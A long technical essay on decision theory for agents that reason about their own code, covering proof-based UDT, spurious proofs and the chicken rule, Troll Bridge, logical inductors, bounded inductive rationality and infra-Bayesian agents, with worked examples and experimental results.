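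When an agent uses this method to make its own choice, the sentences in step 2 are about its own code. A program can't include its own full text as a quotation, because the text would have to be longer than itself. But it can include a template with a blank and an instruction to fill the blank with a quotation of the template. Carrying out the instruction produces the program's complete text. Programmers call this quining.

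The method doesn't require anyone to specify where the agent is. Suppose the other player in the copy game runs the agent's program, rewritten in another language and scrambled. If PA proves that the scrambled program always gives the same output as A(), that proof can be a step in a longer proof about the payoffs. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, makes the same point about a scrambled environment. The proof search therefore identifies copies that someone drawing a graph for FDT has to identify by hand, although it will miss any copy that PA cannot prove to be one.

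### The copy game, line by line

In the copy game, E() runs A() twice, once for each player, and returns the first player's payoff. The possible payoffs, from best to worst, are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the method tries cooperating before defecting, it asks three questions:

1. Does PA prove "if A() = cooperate, then E() = 3"? If A() outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and the payoff is 2, so there is no such proof.
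2. Does PA prove "if A() = defect, then E() = 3"? If A() outputs "defect", both players defect and the payoff is 1, so again there is no proof.
3. Does PA prove "if A() = cooperate, then E() = 2"? It does, from the code of E() alone, by putting "cooperate" in place of both runs of A(). The method returns "cooperate".

The agent cooperates without considering a case in which only one player defects. It also refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail, a problem that defeats CDT and every theory CDT would adopt. Soares and Fallenstein apply the method to a version in which the agent has no chance to modify itself. The best outcome is to lose nothing, and PA proves that refusing leads to it, because a researcher who models A() correctly will not release the virus against an agent that refuses.

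### The principle of explosion

The first two answers in the copy game did not account for how logic treats an "if" statement whose condition is false. "If X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. If PA proves that X is false, it therefore also proves "if X, then Y" for every Y, by the principle of explosion, which says that a contradiction implies everything. If PA could prove that the agent defects, it could also prove "if A() = cooperate, then E() = 3".

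Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with a program that ignores its situation and always outputs Low. In its environment, High leads to an outcome of 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1. Suppose we use the method to find the best act available to this program. PA easily proves that the program does not output Med, and therefore proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If the method tries Med before High, it recommends Med.

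The problem affects more than programs that can only output Low, which arguably have no options and so no best one. Soares and Fallenstein themselves ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that eventually stops, by tracing its run step by step, so it can also prove which acts the program does not perform. The method can therefore give the wrong answer for almost any agent we might describe, and it falls short of the general definition that Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

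### When the method evaluates itself

The exception is an agent that runs the method to make its own choice. Benson-Tilsen (2014) analysed such agents in *UDT with Known Search Order*, and Soares and Fallenstein use the following argument from that work.

Suppose PA proved that the agent will not perform an act *a*. By explosion, PA would also prove that *a* leads to the best outcome on the list. The method checks that outcome first, so it would return either *a* or another act *b* that it reached sooner and that PA also proves leads to the best outcome. If it returned *a*, PA would have proved something false. If it returned *b*, then both "A() = *b*" and "if A() = *b*, then E() = the best outcome" would be true, so the agent would get the best outcome.

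Therefore, either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or there is no act that PA proves the agent won't perform. In the latter case, PA can't prove outcomes by explosion, so it proves at most one outcome for each act. Either way, the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove for any act. The argument doesn't apply to the program that always outputs Low, because that program outputs Low even when the method recommends Med, so nothing PA proved is false.

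The argument assumes that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, and that the method can determine whether a proof exists, however long the proof might be. The second assumption requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop. The method can use the oracle to check whether a program that searches for a certain proof, and stops only when it finds one, will ever stop. If it will, the proof exists. Finally, the search must start from the best outcome.

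### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that searches for proofs in a different way can make a bad decision even when the choice is trivial. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Such a proof seems impossible.

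But one does exist, because of Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P. So PA can prove this conditional only for statements it already proves, which is surprising because one would expect PA to prove it for every P, including false ones. For example, if PA proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove that it is sound, or even that it is consistent.

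Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument runs:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, since its "if" clause is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, because it uses only the code of the agent and the environment.
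5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is called a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, and that is true only because the agent rejects it. Thinking longer would not help, since P is true and the proof contains no mistake.

This happens partly because the agent's code looks only for a proof in favour of the $5. An agent could instead look for proofs about either bill, shortest first, and act on what it finds. It would take the $10 here, because a proof that taking $10 yields $10 is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev makes the environment run a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof must now cover that calculation, while the spurious proof can omit it and stays about the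 same length. A designer who sensibly told the program to start with acts likely to have short proofs could cause this failure by accident.

Slepnev's main example shows that checking the proofs doesn't protect the agent either. The agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it only if it is valid. The program looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and that not taking it yields at most $5. If such a proof exists, the program gives it to the agent, the agent takes the $5, and the proved statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent ends up with $5 even though it acts only on valid proofs.

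Making the agent slightly uncertain about its situation also doesn't help much. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can have the same problem within that 95%.

### Acting against any proof of one's own choice

Vladimir Nesov, who also devised counterfactual mugging, proposed the best-known repair. If the agent finds a proof that it will not perform some act, it immediately performs that act. People call this the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's model of 2011 uses it as the first of three steps:

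1. If PA proves A() ≠ *a* for some act *a*, return *a*.
2. For every act *a*, find a payoff *u* such that PA proves "if A() = *a*, then the payoff is *u*". If some act has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The environment's code runs A() once to fill the opaque box and once to pay the agent. From that code alone, PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that one-boxing yields $42. Then it would prove that the agent does not one-box, so by the first step the agent would one-box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it proves no spurious payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

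An agent can get the same protection from the order in which it searches. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent tests possible payoffs for each act in a fixed order, records the first one that PA proves, and performs the act with the highest recorded payoff. But suppose it tests $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record $0 for the $10 and $5 for the $5, and so wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $5.

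Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent is guaranteed to choose the best act, whatever the payoffs are, if and only if it tests the highest possible payoff first for every act. If PA proved that the agent would not perform some act, that act would then look like the best one, so this search order has the same effect as the chicken rule. Proof-based UDT already has this protection because it starts from the best outcome. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the act and that PA can prove the true payoff of each act.

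The drawback is that the agent protects itself by making sure it cannot predict its own choice. Benson-Tilsen called this unappealing and did not know whether such an agent would delete the rule from its own code if it could. If it would, the agent is reflectively inconsistent in the same way as CDT.

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) describes a version of the chicken rule that needs no oracle. For each act, the program searches proofs in PA in order of length until it finds one that establishes a payoff for that act. If it first finds a proof that it will not perform the act, it performs the act. So if the shortest proof of any payoff for an act has length *n*, PA has no proof of length *n* or less that the program won't perform the act. Otherwise the program would perform it, and PA could prove that it had, which would make PA inconsistent.

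This rules out spurious payoffs that come from first proving that the program won't perform the act. But if the environment contains a long calculation, as in Slepnev's example, a spurious proof of another kind could still be shorter than the natural one, and the program would find it first. The program must also be able to prove some payoff for every act, or it will search forever.

### Troll Bridge

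The chicken rule can also cause a failure. *Troll Bridge*, an essay on Sam Eisenstat's results, describes a troll who will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll blows it up if PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

Assuming that PA is consistent, as almost every mathematician believes, any agent that crosses gets 10. An agent that runs proof-based UDT nevertheless stays where it is. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10":

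1. Suppose that PA proves P, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Its code makes it cross only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it also proves that the agent does not cross. By explosion, it proves that crossing leads to 10, and PA can verify that the agent crosses when it finds that proof. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

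PA therefore proves that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. Benson-Tilsen's theorem does not cover this case, because PA cannot prove the true payoff of crossing without proving its own consistency.

*Troll Bridge* accepts that an agent that relies only on proofs might reasonably stay off a bridge it cannot prove safe, but criticizes the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. This certainty does more harm in a version with probabilities. There, the agent crosses if its probability of crossing is zero, which is the chicken rule again, and otherwise performs the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. An argument like the one above convinces the agent that crossing would cause an explosion. It therefore refuses to cross even if being blown up would lower its utility by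 only 0.000001, and however low a probability it assigns to its own logic being unsound.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply defending *Troll Bridge* compares this to chess. A player considering an odd move should work out where it leads, without assuming that anyone who made it must have gone mad and will play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise the player might reject a good move as mad when the only reason it seems mad is that the player rejects it.

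On this account, proof-based UDT resembles EDT. Under both theories, the agent adds "the agent does *a*" to what it knows and infers what the world is like, as if it had observed the act. The agent deciding whether to cross the bridge treats crossing as a symptom of a fault in its logic, just as a simple EDT agent treats smoking as a symptom of a lesion. This likeness matters because FDT, the other theory that intervenes on the agent's algorithm, was supposed to keep the useful correlations and drop correlations like these.

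Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the dilemma facing an agent that sees a proof that it will take some action. If the agent would then take that action, it is vulnerable to spurious proofs, and if it would not, it is vulnerable to Troll Bridge.

Another proposal was to trust an implication about an act if its proof is much shorter than any proof that the agent won't perform the act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simple counterexample. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and act 2 always pays 5. The agent performs act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 pays 10. By the same reasoning as on the bridge, PA proves that if the agent performs act 1, it gets 0, so the agent performs act 2 and gets 5. If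 PA is consistent, it has no proof that the agent won't perform act 1, so the proposal would have the agent trust this implication even though act 1 would have paid 10.

A designer could also make the agent occasionally choose each act at random, so that it learns from experience what the acts lead to. This requires the agent to face many similar decisions, and it fails against a troll who also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. An agent that reasons about its own exploration finds another proof that crossing is bad. A simple learning program that never reasons about proofs can get past this troll if it starts out optimistic enough to cross deliberately.

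### Oracles, chance and facts beyond proof

Soares and Fallenstein excuse the halting oracle because they wanted a definition of a good decision rather than a program to run. For simple environments, it is possible to work out what the agent would do without an oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) translates agents and environments into provability logic, a system with the symbol □ for "PA proves that". Suppose act 1 pays 10, act 2 pays 5, and the agent performs act 1 exactly when PA proves that doing so pays 10. Write *a* for "the agent performs act 1". The environment pays 10 exactly when *a* is true, so the agent's code becomes

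*a* ↔ □(*a* → *a*)

PA proves "if *a*, then *a*", so *a* is true and the agent performs act 1. In general, if every reference to the agent's own act on the right-hand side is inside a □, such an equation has a solution, and an ordinary program can find it. Problems already written as formulas of this kind therefore don't require an oracle. An agent with only a raw description of its environment would still have to search for proofs.

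Chance is a bigger obstacle. If the opponent in the copy game matches the agent's choice 80% of the time, PA cannot prove that cooperating leads to any particular payoff. The agent needs an expected utility given A() = *a*. But if PA can refute A() = *a*, a probability distribution that respects logic gives it probability zero, and the conditional expectation is undefined, as it is in EDT. Benson-Tilsen considers an analogue of the chicken rule, in which the agent immediately performs any act that has probability zero. In the framework for logical probability that Benson-Tilsen discusses, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal, which is a weak basis for an expectation.

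Some environments also contain facts that PA cannot prove, for instance when the other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do. In the discussion of the 2011 model, Slepnev reported that the Prisoner's Dilemma was trivial in the symmetric case, was moderately difficult when the agents ran different programs, and seemed very hard when the payoffs were unequal.

Even an agent that finds every proof it needs may do badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, also from Slepnev, in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the person perfectly. The person, who has heard only that the agent is a very good predictor, writes 9 and expects it to adapt. The agent proves that its best reply is 1, and gets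 $1. It would have done better if it had been unable to predict the person, or if the person had known that it would not give way.

### The length of the proofs

A program that runs on a real computer can only search for proofs up to some length, so the length of proofs obtained through Löb's theorem matters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P might need to be, given a proof of *k* symbols that P is true if it is provable. The goal is a bound polynomial in *k*, with explicit constants, for even one standard proof system. As a first experiment, the paper suggests running limited proof searches for two specific programs and recording the shortest limit at which they cooperate. The answer would also matter for the five-and-ten problem, because an agent with a limited search takes the $5 only if the spurious proof is short enough to find.

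The newest results are about programs that use proofs to decide how to treat one another. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify a concrete proof system for these programs, with limits on proof length, and express the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They believe theirs is the first treatment of this kind for programs with limited proof searches. Their work includes the solution to an open problem about how two of these programs play against each other. Where an outcome depends on an unanswered question about proof length, they prove a theorem that states the dependence.

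Machine-checked proofs make it much safer to rely on claims about what a given program will do, which matters because small changes to the code can reverse the result. But they don't determine which provable implications an agent should treat as consequences of its acts, since the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem would also pass the check. Slepnev identified this as the larger difficulty in 2011, when he wrote that nobody could say exactly what distinguishes a silly counterfactual from a serious one.

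## Deciding while uncertain what one's own program will output

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point and act. Many of the mathematical facts relevant to its choice will still be unproven, including which act its own code will return. To weigh its options, it needs probabilities for those facts.

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty that thinking alone could remove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that runs a known program. Someone may be unsure of its output because they haven't seen its input, in which case looking will help. They may also be unsure because they haven't worked out what the program does, for instance if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, and then only thinking will help. The laws of probability rule out this second kind of uncertainty because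 if one statement implies another, the implied statement must be at least as probable. "1 + 1 = 2" implies every true statement about the digits of π, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of each of them as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on a given day means a probability of 75% on that day. The market works as follows:

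1. A deductive process publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
2. Traders see the prices so far and place orders to buy or sell. Each trader is an efficient program, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
3. The market fills every order at its listed prices.

Each way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems published by day *n* gives a value for a trader's shares on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means it can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

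Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the theorem appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute prices for sentences that no efficient trader exploits. The main obstacle is self-reference. For example, a sentence can mean "my price today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, it is true and buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither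 at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

Traders can profit from any pattern that an efficient program can detect, until the prices reflect it. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large *n*. Prices of claims about the market's own prices also become accurate, and theorems often have high prices long before their proofs appear. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and it assigns probabilities but does not make decisions.

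### Conditioning on one's own act

The simplest way to build an agent on a logical inductor is to use EDT with prices as credences. On day *n*, the agent chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

Eₙ(U | A = *a*)

where A is the output of the agent's own program. The agent usually doesn't know its choice in advance, so the formula doesn't divide by zero. The difficulty is that its estimates for acts it never takes rest on no data.

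Suppose the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day, and one trader holds most of the market's wealth. This trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The bet is conditional, so if the agent takes the $5, everyone gets their money back. The trader's bets push the estimated value of the $10 close to zero, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders can't profit by correcting the estimate, because a bet on an act the agent doesn't take never pays. A spurious proof would lead the agent to the same choice.

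*Passing Troll Bridge* argues that this example fails for the standard algorithm, which limits each trader's bets by how much it could lose. Nobody can lose by betting on a statement that already has a proof, so once a proof appears that taking the $10 yields $10, even a poor trader can bet enough on it to overwhelm the rich one. The essay tentatively suggests that the agent could take either bill, depending on the order in which proofs appear. If so, a designer still can't rely on it to take the $10.

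### Forced exploration

An obvious remedy is to extend the chicken rule so that the agent performs any act to which the market assigns a probability below 1%. The agent now sometimes takes the $10, so bets against the $10 lose money and the estimate improves. The drawback is that an agent that makes many decisions will eventually try a disastrous act.

Exploration also changes any problem in which someone predicts the agent's choice. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability that the market gave to its taking the $5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly as much information as the agent. If the agent explores 1% of the time and otherwise takes the $5, it usually gets $5 + $99 = $104. When it explores by taking the $10, it gets $10 + $99 = $109, because the market did not predict that this round would be exploratory.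 So the agent learns that taking the $10 is worth $5 more, and switches. The market then gives only a 1% probability to its taking the $5, and the agent ends up with $10 + $1 = $11.

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to predict and imitate the agent. Random defections don't change the prediction, so they look profitable and the agent learns to defect. An EDT agent keeps the useful correlation only if the predictor knows something about the agent's act that the agent doesn't. A stronger predictor that foresaw each exploratory choice would pay about $100 extra whenever the agent explored by taking the $5, so the agent would learn to take the $5.

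Even with a strong predictor, the agent can fail in the way EDT fails in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent sees a fair random bit before choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. When the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 if the predictor predicts that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, for an average of ($5 + $110)/2 = $57.50. But the agent gains nothing from the prediction when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1, its choice has no bearing on what it would have done on 0. It therefore learns to take the $10 in both cases, for an average of about $10.

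Before seeing the bit, the agent would want to bind itself to the better policy, so it is reflectively inconsistent. An updateless agent would rank policies with its prior, but if the bit is the result of a long calculation, a logical inductor has only its earlier prices instead of a fixed prior. It computed those prices with less computing time, and it isn't clear which day's prices the agent should use.

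### Troll Bridge for an agent that learns

According to *Troll Bridge*, the troll who punishes exploration also defeats an agent built on a logical inductor. The agent might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 on each crossing, and then find a proof that makes it stop. *Passing Troll Bridge* identifies the step on which the argument depends. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

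1. Suppose a proof of X appears.
2. Traders can now bet on X without risk, so its price rises to almost $1.
3. The agent expects an explosion if it crosses, so it crosses only to explore.
4. The troll blows up the bridge on those crossings, so X is true.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and the proof eventually appears.

The agent's record of safe crossings doesn't help, because the market puts more weight on a proof than on any amount of experience.

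*Passing Troll Bridge* proposes blocking the second step by capping how many shares a trader can trade at once, even on a proved statement. A rich trader that keeps betting on a safe crossing can then outweigh traders who rely on the proof. The agent keeps crossing, the bets usually win, and the trader gets richer. Since a proof of X would no longer stop the agent from crossing, the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

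The essay calls this solution hacky, and one step relies on an unproved conjecture that the other traders will almost never catch up. The cap also lets some efficient traders exploit the market, so the market no longer fits the definition of a logical inductor, although the essay argues that it keeps all the useful properties. A more basic weakness is that the designer must supply a trader rich enough to keep the agent crossing, which comes close to telling the agent in advance that the bridge is safe.

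### Betting on what an option will pay

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Garrabrant with pointing out that maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor fails. Its theory avoids the problem by not using estimates for acts the agent doesn't take. The agent faces an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. The theory defines no reward for the options the agent passed over.

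A simplified version of the Adversarial Offer illustrates why a theory of decision must allow agents to be uncertain about what their own programs will output. A safe option always pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. No agent can know every logical fact and always choose the better option here, because whichever option it chose, the other would pay more.

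In their theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent may go on rejecting it only if it has tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises grows without limit.

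An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis starts with no money and receives a small allowance each round. It bids the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it always gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, and so does the agent's average overestimate.

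In the choice between the bills, suppose the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 is right every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates and average reward must therefore rise to 1, so it takes the $10 almost every time. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless can't prevent this, because a low bid loses the auction. In a logical inductor, by contrast, a rich trader can keep the estimate for an untaken act low without losing money.

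More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward, it learns to get at least that much on average. It therefore learns to choose the safe option in the simplified Adversarial Offer and to one-box in Newcomb's problem. It can also learn to make choices that depend on mathematical facts it cannot compute. Suppose it can take a known amount *x* or a bet that pays 1 or 0 depending on a remote binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict such digits, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5 will earn more on average than it promises. The agent therefore learns to bet when *x* is below 0.5 and to take *x* when it is above.

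Researchers usually judge learning agents by regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best option would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because of a problem like Newcomb's. If the agent chooses option 1 with probability *p*, option 1 is worth 1/4 + *p*/2 and option 2 is worth *p*/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 1 earns 3/4, but its regret is 1/4 because option 2 would have earned 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 earns 1/4 and has no regret. Defenders of CDT would again prefer the second agent.

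The theory has limits as a basis for design. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent pursues only the reward for its current decision. The agent also has to run more slowly than the hypotheses it considers, since no agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit can run within that limit. It doesn't need a separate exploration step that a troll could punish, because it tests hypotheses through its ordinary choices. No single test can ruin the agent in the model, where every reward is between 0 and 1, but outside the model an option that looks promising might cause irreversible damage the first time the agent tries it.

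### Sets of distributions and worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, deals with the possibility that none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes its environment. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of them does. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that this requires the agent to be more complex than its environment, which it is not if the environment contains similar agents or agents that can predict it. Suppose Alice and Bob each want a strategy that does well against every strategy in some class. Such a strategy may lie outside the class, and if both players use one that does, each faces an opponent that their own hypotheses exclude.

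An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. It gives each option a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and the agent judges the option by the worst of them. If hypothesis *h* gives option *x* the set *h*(*x*), the value of the option is

v(*x*) = the minimum of E(reward) over all distributions in *h*(*x*)

and the agent wants the option for which this is highest. A hypothesis might specify only that an option pays at least 0.4 on average. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a class of hypotheses that make a prediction about one recommended action in each state and none about the others, much like the promises in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction.

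This approach also measures regret, but it compares the agent's earnings with the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, not with what other options would have earned. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave a learning algorithm for a large class of these problems and proved an upper bound on its regret. Kosoy and Pathak report that total regret over T rounds grows like √T, so the average per round shrinks to zero. They also found a special case in which an efficient program achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so no efficient program can solve them unless P equals NP.

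The simplest version of their program starts with an optimistic guess, chooses the option with the best worst case under that guess, and revises the guess when the average results fall outside it. Like the auction, it learns about new options by acting on favourable claims about them, so it needs no random exploration.

### Representing a predictor

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* represents a perfect predictor by including the predicted policy in the environment's hidden state. The agent assigns no probabilities to what this policy might be and considers the worst case. If the agent then takes an action that the predicted policy rules out, the model treats the situation as a contradiction and deletes the probability assigned to it.

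The model measures outcomes as losses, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Deleted probability adds no loss, so a contradiction never makes the worst case worse. In Newcomb's problem, the losses are:

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0 | contradiction: 0 |
| Two-box | contradiction: 0 | 1 |

The worst case is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. According to *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an EDT agent would do the same if it were certain that the predictor makes no mistakes. That post uses a different device, the "Nirvana trick", to disregard wrong predictions. The agent gets an enormous reward whenever it proves the predictor wrong, so a wrong prediction can never be the worst case.

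The two theories disagree about counterfactual mugging. Let the loss be 0 for receiving $10,000, 0.99 for receiving nothing, and 1 for paying $100. If Omega correctly expects the agent to pay, a paying agent has an average loss of 0.5. If Omega wrongly expects a refusal, the model deletes the half of the probability in which the coin lands tails and the agent pays, which leaves a loss of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The worst case is therefore 0.5 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, when Omega expects the refusal. So the agent pays, whereas an EDT agent refuses once it has seen tails.

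An infra-Bayesian agent still pays after seeing tails because of how it updates. Its beliefs are a set of elements, each made up of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset *b*. An element values a payoff function *f* at

λ × E_μ(*f*) + *b*

When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps the value they contributed by adding it to *b*. Its ranking of policies therefore stays as it was before the observation.

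This method doesn't handle every predictor. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If she wrongly expects the agent to take both, she leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box and can't show that she was wrong, so the model deletes nothing. In the worst case, the box is empty whatever the agent's policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer one-boxing. If she occasionally fills the box by accident, the agent can contradict her prediction. Over many rounds, these contradictions remove almost all the probability that she is consistently wrong.

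### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It works on problems where no state of the environment carries over between rounds. They first gave it a single element of belief and no worst case to consider, and its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four environments with two options, or "arms".

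Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on two arms whose probabilities of giving a reward of 1 could change every round in unknown ways, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret can be at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, compared with 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always chooses arm 1. They compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these agents chose arm 1. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

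In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which was the best policy in each case. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold for EDT. The researchers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that the program computes the intended policy, but not that an agent could discover that someone is predicting it.

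In the most informative experiment, agents chose between two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher chance of reward was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents did, and they either maximized expected value (the greedy method) or used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true.

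| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
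| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. Its caution led to high regret when most worlds were safe. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent typically chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

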